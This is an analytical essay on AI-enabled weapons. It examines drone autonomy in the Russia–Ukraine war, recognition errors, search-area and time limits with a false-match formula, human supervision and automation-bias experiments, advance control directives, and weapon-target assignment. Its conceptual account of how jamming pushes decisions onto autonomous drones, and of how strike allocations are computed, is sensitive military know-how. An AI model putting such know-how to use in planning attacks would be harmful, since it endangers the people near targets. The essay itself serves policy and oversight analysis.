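In the war between Russia and Ukraine, most of the AI on attack drones has helped pilots hit targets they had already chosen. Ukrainians call this last-mile navigation. With the VGI-9 system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and switches on the lock. The software then flies the final approach and can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and does much the same when the pilot flips a switch.

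A tracker of this kind only has to follow the object the pilot selected, which is why these drones are semi-autonomous. It doesn't have to recognise the object as a tank, but it can still lose track of it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

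Frontline operators told CSIS that small drones flown by video succeed in about 10–15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so a unit often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from soldiers and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. CSIS also says that success becomes three to four times more likely, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but a starting rate of 10% would imply a seven- or eightfold increase.

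The figures measure how often a drone reaches the target its pilot picked. A drone that reliably hit the wrong vehicle because its pilot picked it by mistake would still score well, so an 80% success rate is not evidence that the software recognises 80% of tanks.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. The newsletter Trench Art dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range drones.

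### How jamming moves decisions on board

A drone pilot needs a radio link to see the target and steer. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that disrupt the link within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A pilot who locks onto the target from outside that radius still chooses what to attack, but the drone can then complete the attack on its own.

Jamming further from the target causes a different problem, because a pilot who loses the link before a target comes into view has nothing to lock onto. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so that pilots struggled to stay connected after launch. A drone that loses its link this early must abort the mission, fly on in case the link returns, or find a target itself. VGI-9 has a cruise mode for the second option,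 which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

Hills and buildings also block radio signals, and the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. CSIS reports that even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. A lorry at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Jamming doesn't make autonomous target selection inevitable, though. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, partly because machine vision was taking too long to mature. Jammers can't disrupt the signal in a cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But a drone can fly only as far as its cable allows, and the pressure to automate is greatest at longer distances.

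### Drones that choose for themselves

Reports differ on how much human control there is over the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Swift Beat. Ukraine began using it in combat in spring 2026, and Kyiv Post's *Kyiv's Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* gives it a range of 150 kilometres and a cost of $5,000 to $10,000. Its software recognises military targets in the camera image. According to United24 Media's *Ukraine deploys ex-Google CEO-backed AI Hornet drones against Russian logistics*, which cites the German newspaper *Bild*, the software highlights and ranks objects, and an operator approves a target before the strike. But NV's *Hornet vs Zebra* says that detection, final guidance and impact happen in "fully automated modes".

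Both descriptions could be accurate, because the drone might detect targets automatically and still wait for approval, or have one mode that waits and another that doesn't. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that the Hornet can complete a precise hit after its operator loses contact. This is guidance if the operator has already approved the target, but if the link fails before approval and the drone attacks anyway, the drone has selected the target itself.

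A Ukrainian commander told NV that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. The commander credited the Hornet's AI, low price and ready supply, so the increase can't be attributed to recognition alone.

A person who approves each target may have little information beyond the software's output. Vasyl Martyshchenko, reporting for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic user who says that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away when "you may not even see" it. An operator who approves a square around something indistinct has selected a target by the American definition, but has hardly checked what it is.

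Drones that select targets without approval were reported before the Hornet. The Institute for the Study of War cited a Ukrainian expert who said that Russian drones were flying in groups of up to six in May 2025. They reportedly detected, classified and selected targets with no operator authorising the final strike, and Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in what looked like trials. The same month, Ukraine's digital minister announced a "mothership" that could reportedly find and strike targets with two smaller drones. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous these systems really were.

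Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an earlier test, from around mid-2024, in which Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. It treats the report as unconfirmed. In Syzov's account, the drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a designated area, and the developers say that destroyed equipment and dead soldiers turned up there afterwards. This is weak evidence of how well the drones chose targets, because bodies and wreckage in a heavily contested area could have several causes and don't show what else the drones nearly attacked.

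The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza (2026), summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage from this and other Molniya drones. They found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The minicomputer was unencrypted, so they could inspect its terrain images, used for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the station and it was supposed to pick out something there, such as a propane tank.

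The missing antenna means that a pilot could not have steered the drone to its target. It doesn't prove that the drone selected the target itself, because a drone can also fly to a preset point with no operator and no target recognition. The code is stronger evidence, but it comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the chips the best evidence yet that Russia is experimenting with AI. Together, the findings make autonomous selection likely.

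A person apparently chose the petrol station, and the drone had to choose an object within it. The tanks at a named station are arguably a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition. A network can learn to label propane tanks by their appearance, but appearance doesn't show whether a tank serves an army or local motorists. At a petrol station in a city, it probably serves motorists.

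The deaths may not have resulted from a recognition error. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded short of its intended target; if so, better recognition would not have helped the people beside the building.

It is unclear how many such drones Russia uses. Three days before the attack, Viktor Kostenko (2026) reported in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, but Ukrainian officials later described tests that had started in May. Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister. No deaths have been reported from these tests so far.

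### Unfamiliar conditions, camouflage and decoys

A network is most reliable on images that resemble its training pictures. The Avengers team learned this early in the war. It had trained its first models on footage of Russian vehicle columns driving past fixed roadside cameras. After Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine, few vehicles moved along those roads, and the new footage came from drones. The same kinds of vehicle now appeared from other angles and in other sizes, so the old models became much less useful. The team had to change how it prepared data and trained its models.

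Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make cameras and infrared sensors less effective. A single accuracy figure can hide the effect. A hypothetical network that labels 95% of summer pictures correctly, but only 60% of pictures with snow, would score 91.5% overall on a test set with nine-tenths summer pictures and one-tenth snow pictures. A commander who relied on that score in snow would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy.

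Most published figures for the drones in Ukraine are recognition distances, and they conflict. CSIS reports that recognition now works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer told an outlet cited by the Institute for the Study of War that cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* gives 300 to 500 metres for the Hornet. Differences in cameras and targets could explain much of the disagreement, and so could companies' optimism about their own products.

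These distances don't measure how often the software mislabels an object. CSIS reports a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound, but Zvook only warns air defences. A comparable figure for software that guides a warhead would have to be reported with the weather, terrain and mix of vehicles in the test.

Camouflage makes a target look less like the training pictures, so the network may miss it, while a decoy such as an inflatable tank looks enough like them to attract a strike. CSIS says in one place that AI can identify decoys and camouflaged targets that people miss, and in another that decoys and camouflage confound recognition algorithms. Both can be true, because a network can learn to tell real tanks from a familiar kind of decoy if it has enough labelled examples of each and the sensor can detect a difference. It may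 well mistake a new decoy for a real tank until engineers collect more pictures and retrain it.

Zvook's developers need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new weapon to retrain their software to recognise its sound. Rafael plans to update its software with images recorded during SPICE-250 attacks, and Weiss said that such updates must be more agile than the enemy's efforts to conceal or change its appearance. When software is updated often, a commander's experience with one version may be a poor guide to how the next behaves.

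### The same tanks on both sides

Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet tanks and armoured vehicles, and each has captured vehicles from the other. A network trained to recognise a particular model of Russian tank will probably also recognise that model in Ukrainian service. Better cameras would not solve this, because the label "T-72" may be correct even when the tank belongs to the wrong army.

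Engineers could use separate labels for Russian and Ukrainian T-72s, but someone would have to know which army owned the tank in every training picture. The visible differences, such as painted symbols or added armour, are also superficial. Mud can cover a symbol, and crews can repaint a captured tank. The network might also learn differences that have nothing to do with the tanks. If most pictures of Russian tanks came from attack drones and most pictures of Ukrainian tanks came from soldiers on the ground, it could learn to tell the camera angles apart and still score well in tests.

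Location is usually a better guide to ownership. A military vehicle far behind Russian lines is almost certainly Russian, so a drone that can recognise only vehicle types is easier to use there. Ukraine's AI-assisted drones now attack lorries, fuel tankers and railway wagons up to 150 miles behind the front, according to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. At that distance the drones are less likely to hit Ukrainian forces by mistake, but civilians in occupied territory also drive lorries, often on the same roads.

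Near the front, the two armies' vehicles may be only a few kilometres apart, and the line between them can move within hours. A drone relying on location must also know where it is. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the country's long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and landscape contours with stored satellite images. If a drone close to the front misjudged its position by a few kilometres, it could correctly identify a tank but attack its own side.

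## Limits set before launch and supervision afterwards

A commander can control how many vehicles an autonomous weapon comes across by limiting the area it covers and how long it operates. The commander can set these limits on the morning of an attack, when it is too late to retrain the weapon's neural network, and they still apply if nobody can contact the weapon after launch. Supervision is a separate safeguard, in which a person either approves each strike or watches the weapon and can stop it.

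### The limits a user can set

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, describes three kinds of control in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. People can restrict the weapon itself, including where and how long it operates. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. Or they can supervise the weapon while it works and intervene if necessary.

The most familiar restriction is on area. Soldiers often call the permitted area a kill box. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes an example in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed a small weapon called LOCAAS to find missile launchers that fired and then moved. It could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything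 that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it because the department's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

A time limit stops the search after a set period. Under the department's directive, a weapon that can't finish its attack within the time its commander intended must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. LOCAAS would have needed a data link to make that request, and Work says a link would have added costs and given an enemy something new to attack.

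A delay before the search can also enlarge the search area. The American TASM anti-ship missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew towards a ship's estimated position. If its radar found nothing there, it searched everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 28 kilometres of its starting point, an area of roughly 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour, the area would be four times as large.

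A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage. Each Harpy can strike only once because it destroys itself when it attacks, but a commander who launches ten has permitted ten strikes. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 of the "skeet" munitions that look for armoured vehicles, so it permits up to 40 strikes. The bomb has a tight limit on area instead. According to Work, it is most effective against targets within 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres. The LOCAAS box was about 2,300 times as large.

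Users can limit the directions in which a stationary gun or missile launcher fires. A gun restricted to a 60-degree sector covers a sixth of the area it could cover by firing all round. Air-defence crews use engagement zones for a similar purpose. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) explains that these zones draw on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. A zone can therefore fail to protect an airliner that has left its expected route.

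Self-destruction or automatic deactivation enforces a time limit on a weapon that nobody can recall. Without either, a weapon that runs out of fuel could remain dangerous on the ground long after the attack. Some guns fire shells that destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the danger from shots that miss.

### How area and time add up

A simple formula gives the number of false matches to expect from a search:

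expected false matches ≈ (dA + rT) × f

Here d is the number of non-target vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area in square kilometres, r is the number of non-target vehicles that arrive per hour, T is the search time in hours, and f is the share of non-target vehicles that the weapon mistakes for targets. The term dA is the number of non-target vehicles already in the area, and rT is the number that arrive during the search.

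Suppose a weapon searches 50 square kilometres for two hours, in an area that starts with 2 such vehicles per square kilometre and that 20 more enter each hour. It will come across 100 + 40 = 140 of them. If it falsely matches 1%, the expected number of false matches is 1.4. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^140, or about 75%.

The same weapon could instead search 5 square kilometres in a single pass, too quickly for more vehicles to arrive. It would then encounter 10 vehicles and produce 0.1 false matches on average, with about a 10% chance of at least one. The table also shows what happens if the commander tightens only one limit.

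| Area | Search time | Non-target vehicles | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sq km | 2 hours | 140 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 50 sq km | Single pass | 100 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 5 sq km | 2 hours | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 sq km | Single pass | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |

The third row probably overstates the chance of a false match, because fewer vehicles would drive into a smaller area. If traffic crosses the boundary evenly, arrivals are proportional to the boundary's length, and a square with a tenth of the area has about a third of the perimeter. With roughly 6 arrivals an hour instead of 20, the chance falls to about 20%.

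Of the other safeguards, keeping civilian traffic out reduces d and r in the formula, while a better sensor or a more distinctive target profile reduces f. A commander can change the area and the time within minutes, but engineers may take years to build a better sensor.

A false match leads to a false strike only if the weapon still has a warhead. A weapon with one warhead can make at most one false strike, and none if it strikes a real target first. The chance of a false strike is therefore 75% only if there is no real target for it to strike.

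The formula has at least three weaknesses. First, false matches are rarely independent, since tractors of the same model tend to match together. An average of 1.4 could mean ten false matches in 14% of missions and none in the rest. The chance of at least one false match would then be 14% rather than 75%, but a weapon with many munitions could destroy ten tractors in one attack.

Second, the formula counts each vehicle once, but a weapon that circles for two hours may scan a parked lorry many times. If each scan carried a separate 1% risk, ten scans would carry a risk of almost 10%. Long searches can therefore be riskier than the formula implies.

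Third, the commander has to estimate the traffic. If refugees filled the roads and there were 10 vehicles per square kilometre instead of 2, the longer search in the example would produce 5.4 false matches on average, even though the weapon was working exactly as it did in testing.

A hypothetical example helps to explain the unease about LOCAAS. With 2 vehicles per square kilometre and a 1% false-match rate, a single pass over LOCAAS's full search box would produce about 3 false matches. At the same density, the area that suits a CBU-105 would contain, on average, less than one non-target vehicle.

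### Approving a strike or vetoing it

Specialists say a human is "in the loop" if an operator must approve each strike, and "on the loop" if the weapon strikes unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator does nothing because they are distracted or unsure, the weapon therefore holds fire under the first arrangement and strikes under the second.

Under both arrangements, the operator often sees the software's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them. Software in the American Patriot air-defence system classifies the objects its radar tracks and shows them as symbols on a screen. A drone operator may have video, but the software may already have drawn a box around one vehicle. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which AI highlights a single building while the attacking aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can reject that building, but can't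 easily consider a better option that the software has filtered out.

The time an operator has to intervene varies widely. Bode and Watts report that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use their veto. If a radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away travelling at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 30 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach it. An operator attacking a parked lorry usually has no such deadline. The drone can often circle again while the operator looks more closely, unless it is short of fuel, the link is failing or the lorry is about to leave. Deadlines in air defence are therefore a poor reason to rush attacks on vehicles.

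The number of weapons also affects whether people can supervise them after launch. The skeets from a CBU-105 attack within seconds of release, and Work points out that approving each attack would take 40 operators, each watching one munition.

If the radio link fails, a weapon that needs a person's approval can't strike, which protects bystanders but lets the enemy defeat the weapon with a jammer. A weapon subject only to a veto keeps operating without a supervisor. Designers can make it stop when the link fails, but then a jammer can defeat it too, as it can any weapon that depends on a person reaching it by radio.

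The false-match formula can include supervision. In the example with 1.4 expected false matches, an operator who caught 90% of them would reduce the expected number of false strikes to 0.14, with a 13% chance of at least one. If the link worked only half the time and the weapon kept attacking without it, the operator would catch only 45% of the false matches. The expected number of false strikes would then be 0.77, with a 54% chance of at least one.

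A weapon could also follow different rules when it is out of contact. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, it has only the camera, and it may have to withdraw because the camera alone is not enough to justify a strike.

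Requiring approval doesn't help if someone close to the weapon can fire without it. In January 2020 the Iranian crew of a Tor-M1 air-defence system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Iran's account, which Bode and Watts summarise, the operator tried to ask higher command for permission but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. The crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them. If so, losing the link took the commander out of the decision but did not prevent the crew from firing.

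### Experiments on trusting the machine

Even an operator with a working link and enough time may simply agree with the software. In a statement to other governments, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), the United States said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgement.

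Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Either can cause a wrong strike, the first when the machine is wrong and the second when it is right.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used three visible features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they received a suggestion after answering and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the source had extensive testing and training,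 and whether the suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence. In their view, people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, and those who know more recognise its limits.

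The pattern is plausible, but switching is not necessarily a mistake. A participant who switched to a correct answer used the advice well. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so the results don't show how a trained operator would behave.

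Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials where the advice was right. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

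Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this because the cadets also did much better in practice (77% correct, against 52% for the public) and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also sensibly switched more often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested.

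Both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, the figure also seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that people distrusted the AI.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the first of its two experiments, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. They were never told whether they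 had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Those who reversed had also been less sure of their first answer. But participants still gave random advice far too much weight. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create uncertainty and high stakes, and say that it doesn't model real military targeting.

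Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system, found the opposite tendency. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when a human officer, not the AI, had supplied the intelligence, especially when heavy collateral damage was likely. More detailed information removed the difference. These results come from the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026), as reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) describes the work, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

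Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and that much writing on the subject assumes it. This is a useful corrective, but lower approval of AI recommendations doesn't show that people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Someone could distrust every AI suggestion slightly and still miss most of the AI's errors. An explanation that raises approval helps only if it doesn't raise approval equally for wrong targets.

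The experiments don't support a single rate of automation bias, which seems to depend on the task, the participants' skill and the apparent quality of the adviser. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time or unrelated to the truth, whereas a fielded weapon system might be right for weeks. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that holds for weapons, supervisors will be less alert to errors when the software is more reliable.

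Evidence from combat is sparse and disputed. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets proposed by Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that commanders had chosen what level of confidence to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision when they set that level, before operators approved any targets.

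### Does supervision still amount to control?

Bode and Watts argue that human control of air defences has become nominal in some situations. They catalogued 28 systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the Patriot, which destroyed two allied jets in 2003. As machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling the system to watching it. They now have little to do for long periods, and may then have only seconds to find a mistake in a process they can't see.

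In their view, useful supervision requires an operator who understands how the system selects targets, knows what is happening around it, and can question its conclusions. They quote John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army and found few points at which operators could influence its decisions. They also worry that governments, after decades of using such systems, now see this reduced role as normal and will accept it for new weapons.

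This account convincingly explains how a veto can exist formally but be almost useless in practice. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the detailed cases are all failures, and nobody would write an accident report about an operator who stopped a bad engagement. The Iranian case also seems to involve a person who fired in error rather than one who failed to stop a machine.

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Work blames mental overload and thinks better automation might have prevented the attack. More human involvement would not obviously have saved the passengers. Bode and Watts would reply that blaming the crew ignores how the equipment shaped the crew's decisions, though the two explanations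 could both be true.

Work makes the military case for relying on limits. Work argues that an attack meets the American standard of appropriate human judgement if a person decides to begin it, knows how the weapon should behave, and keeps the weapon within approved boundaries of space and time, even if nobody supervises the later steps. Commanders have never been able to supervise an unguided bomb after release. If they had to supervise every guided munition, they might choose less precise weapons and cause more harm.

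According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a human in the loop can make some systems less effective, such as those that defend ships at superhuman speed. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) objects that the idea of a fully autonomous weapon does not reflect military planning, in which people make many of the decisions beforehand.

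Work's argument is strongest for the CBU-105, where a person has chosen a group of vehicles in a small area and the attack is over within seconds. It is weaker for a weapon that searches 160 square kilometres, because the commander knows much less about what it will find. Work cites the decision not to field LOCAAS as evidence of American caution, but the decision also suggests that the department did not consider a boundary sufficient just because a person had set it. Work's principles require limits on space and time but do not specify how tight they should be, and much of the disagreement is about this.

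Defina argues that users must be able to judge a specific attack while it is under way, and that earlier decisions cannot replace this control. On this view, weapons may have to operate slowly enough for users to make those judgements. That seems achievable for many drone attacks on vehicles, but it would rule out some missile defences, or at least make them much less effective, because the incoming missile's speed limits the time available to respond.

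If a supervisor has only a few seconds to veto an attack, the limits set before launch have to provide most of the protection. A commander shouldn't justify a larger search area by pointing to a supervisor who probably couldn't intervene. It is safer to set the area and time limits as if the communications link will fail, and to treat any errors the supervisor catches as a bonus. This would make the weapon somewhat less useful when the link works, so commanders may be reluctant to accept it.

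Limits on area and time can't make up for every loose target profile. Bode and Watts explain that the Patriot's software has to accept a range of speeds and flight paths, because very precise criteria would miss real missiles. A person sets that range but may not foresee every aircraft that falls within it.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes formally recording decisions before launch in an advance control directive, which would set out what an autonomous system may do when people can't contact it or react quickly enough. Commanders would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. They could then think carefully about situations that would leave no time for thought in combat.

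The directive would describe the system and the conditions it can handle, such as terrain and weather. It would list the permitted missions and their limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and the safety procedures. It would also name who is responsible for which decisions and specify what the system must record for later review. Devitt says that any justified use should have such a document, but does not say which weapons should have permission to attack.

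The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. But Devitt cites evidence that these directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients can't anticipate every choice. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that a weapon, unlike a patient, can have a narrow set of functions and won't change its mind about the agreement.

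That answer deals with only part of the problem. A weapon that follows its instructions exactly will also follow them when they no longer suit the situation. Also, patients mostly risk their own lives, while a commander's directive mainly endangers other people. Devitt recognises that commanders' consent is meaningful only if they are fully informed, and that they may be morally and legally responsible for the results, but the people near the target have no say.

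A directive would be more useful if it also recorded the assumptions behind its limits. A commander who approved a two-hour search because they expected 2 vehicles per square kilometre could record that estimate and an instruction to withdraw if there were many more. The weapon would then need to count the vehicles it rejected. Recognition software that ignores everything outside its target library could not do this, so the weapon would keep searching even if traffic were much heavier than expected.

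## Giving objectives to groups of weapons

When a commander launches ten weapons at once instead of one, the weapons have to be divided among the targets. If each weapon attacks the most valuable target it finds, several may hit the same radar and leave the other targets undamaged. Researchers call the problem of deciding which weapon should attack which target the weapon-target assignment problem. A program that solves it can run in a headquarters or on the weapons themselves, and people have to express what they want as numbers for the program to use.

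### The assignment formula

Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard version. Each target has a value V, and each weapon has a probability p of destroying a given target. The program looks for the assignment that leaves the least expected value standing:

minimise the sum, over all targets, of V × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ...

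Each weapon assigned to the target contributes a factor of (1 − p). The product of these factors is the chance that the target survives every weapon. A target that no weapon attacks keeps its full value.

Suppose two weapons each have a 70% chance of destroying whatever they attack, and there are two targets, a radar worth 10 and a missile launcher worth 6. Sending one weapon at each target leaves an expected surviving target value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8. Sending both at the radar leaves 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 + 6 = 6.9, so the program sends one at each. Now suppose a staff officer values the radar at 100 because aircraft have to cross the valley within the hour.

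| Value of radar | Value of launcher | Left if the weapons split | Left if both attack the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 31.8 | 15 |

With the higher value, both weapons go to the radar and nothing attacks the launcher, even though the weapons, sensors and targets are the same as before. By setting V, the officer has largely decided what the weapons hit, without assigning a target to either one.

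A second weapon sent to the radar is useful only if the first one fails, which happens 30% of the time, so sending both weapons to the radar is better once 30% of the radar's value exceeds the launcher's whole value. In this example, that happens when the radar is worth more than 20. An officer might see little difference between 18 and 22, but at 22 both weapons go to the radar and the launcher is not attacked. A ranked list of targets, such as a NATO headquarters produces, doesn't show whether to send both weapons to the radar, because the radar ranks first whether it is worth 10 or 100.

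People don't always set V directly. In the air defence process that Pytlak and colleagues describe, software classifies each incoming aircraft or missile and estimates, partly from its behaviour, how likely it is to strike something the defenders want to protect. The most threatening objects then get priority. If V comes from an estimate like this, people have chosen the rule that produces the values but may never see the values themselves, and an error in recognising one object can change which weapon goes where across the whole group.

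Computers assign weapons to targets because the number of possible assignments grows quickly. Two weapons and two targets allow 4, and ten of each allow 10 billion. According to Pytlak and colleagues, a program that solves the basic formula directly needs at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets, though newer methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. They also treat a harder version in which new targets appear at random. Their program plans several stages ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again using any new information. If weapons already in flight replan this way, a commander who approved the first plan may not have seen the plan they are following ten minutes later.

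### What the formula leaves out

The standard formula has no term for doubt about what a target is. Suppose the radar, again worth 10, is certain to be a radar, but there is a 40% chance that the supposed launcher is a civilian lorry. The launcher's expected value falls from 6 to 3.6. Splitting the weapons now leaves an expected surviving value of 4.08, compared with 4.5 for sending both at the radar, so the program still sends a weapon at the doubtful object.

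It does so because the calculation includes no penalty for destroying a lorry. If an engineer added a penalty of 20 for each lorry destroyed, splitting would score 4.08 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 20 = 9.68, and both weapons would go to the radar. In this example, any penalty above 1.5 would have that result. Leaving the penalty out has the same effect as setting it to zero, though people may reasonably dislike putting a number on a lorry and its driver.

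Pytlak and colleagues' version also assigns every weapon to exactly one target, so it can't keep a weapon in reserve. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) includes variants that count the cost of each weapon fired. In the original example, the weapon sent at the launcher removes 4.2 of expected value, so a program that could hold fire would keep that weapon back if using it cost more than 4.2.

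A less obvious weakness is that multiplying the survival chances assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently. Two drones with the same software, facing the same jammer, may well fail together. If they always do, sending a second one at the same target adds nothing. Sending both at the radar worth 100 would then leave 0.3 × 100 + 6 = 36, not 15. Splitting them would be better, since that still leaves 31.8. A planner who overlooks this could pick the worse assignment and underestimate the remaining value by more than half.

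### Golden Horde

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested weapons that divide targets among themselves. Engineers fitted Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided glide bomb, with radios, a processor and a seeker that can home in on GPS jammers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* explains that the bombs used "plays", which are ready-made group behaviours that the bombs can switch on or off when certain conditions hold. Mission planners also loaded rules of engagement before take-off, and Janes reports that the system could choose only from the set plays and could not violate those rules.

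In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. The jammer was not the top priority under the planners' rules, so the software passed over it and identified the two highest-ranked targets. Both bombs struck a fail-safe location instead of those targets because an improper software load kept the guidance commands from reaching the navigation system.

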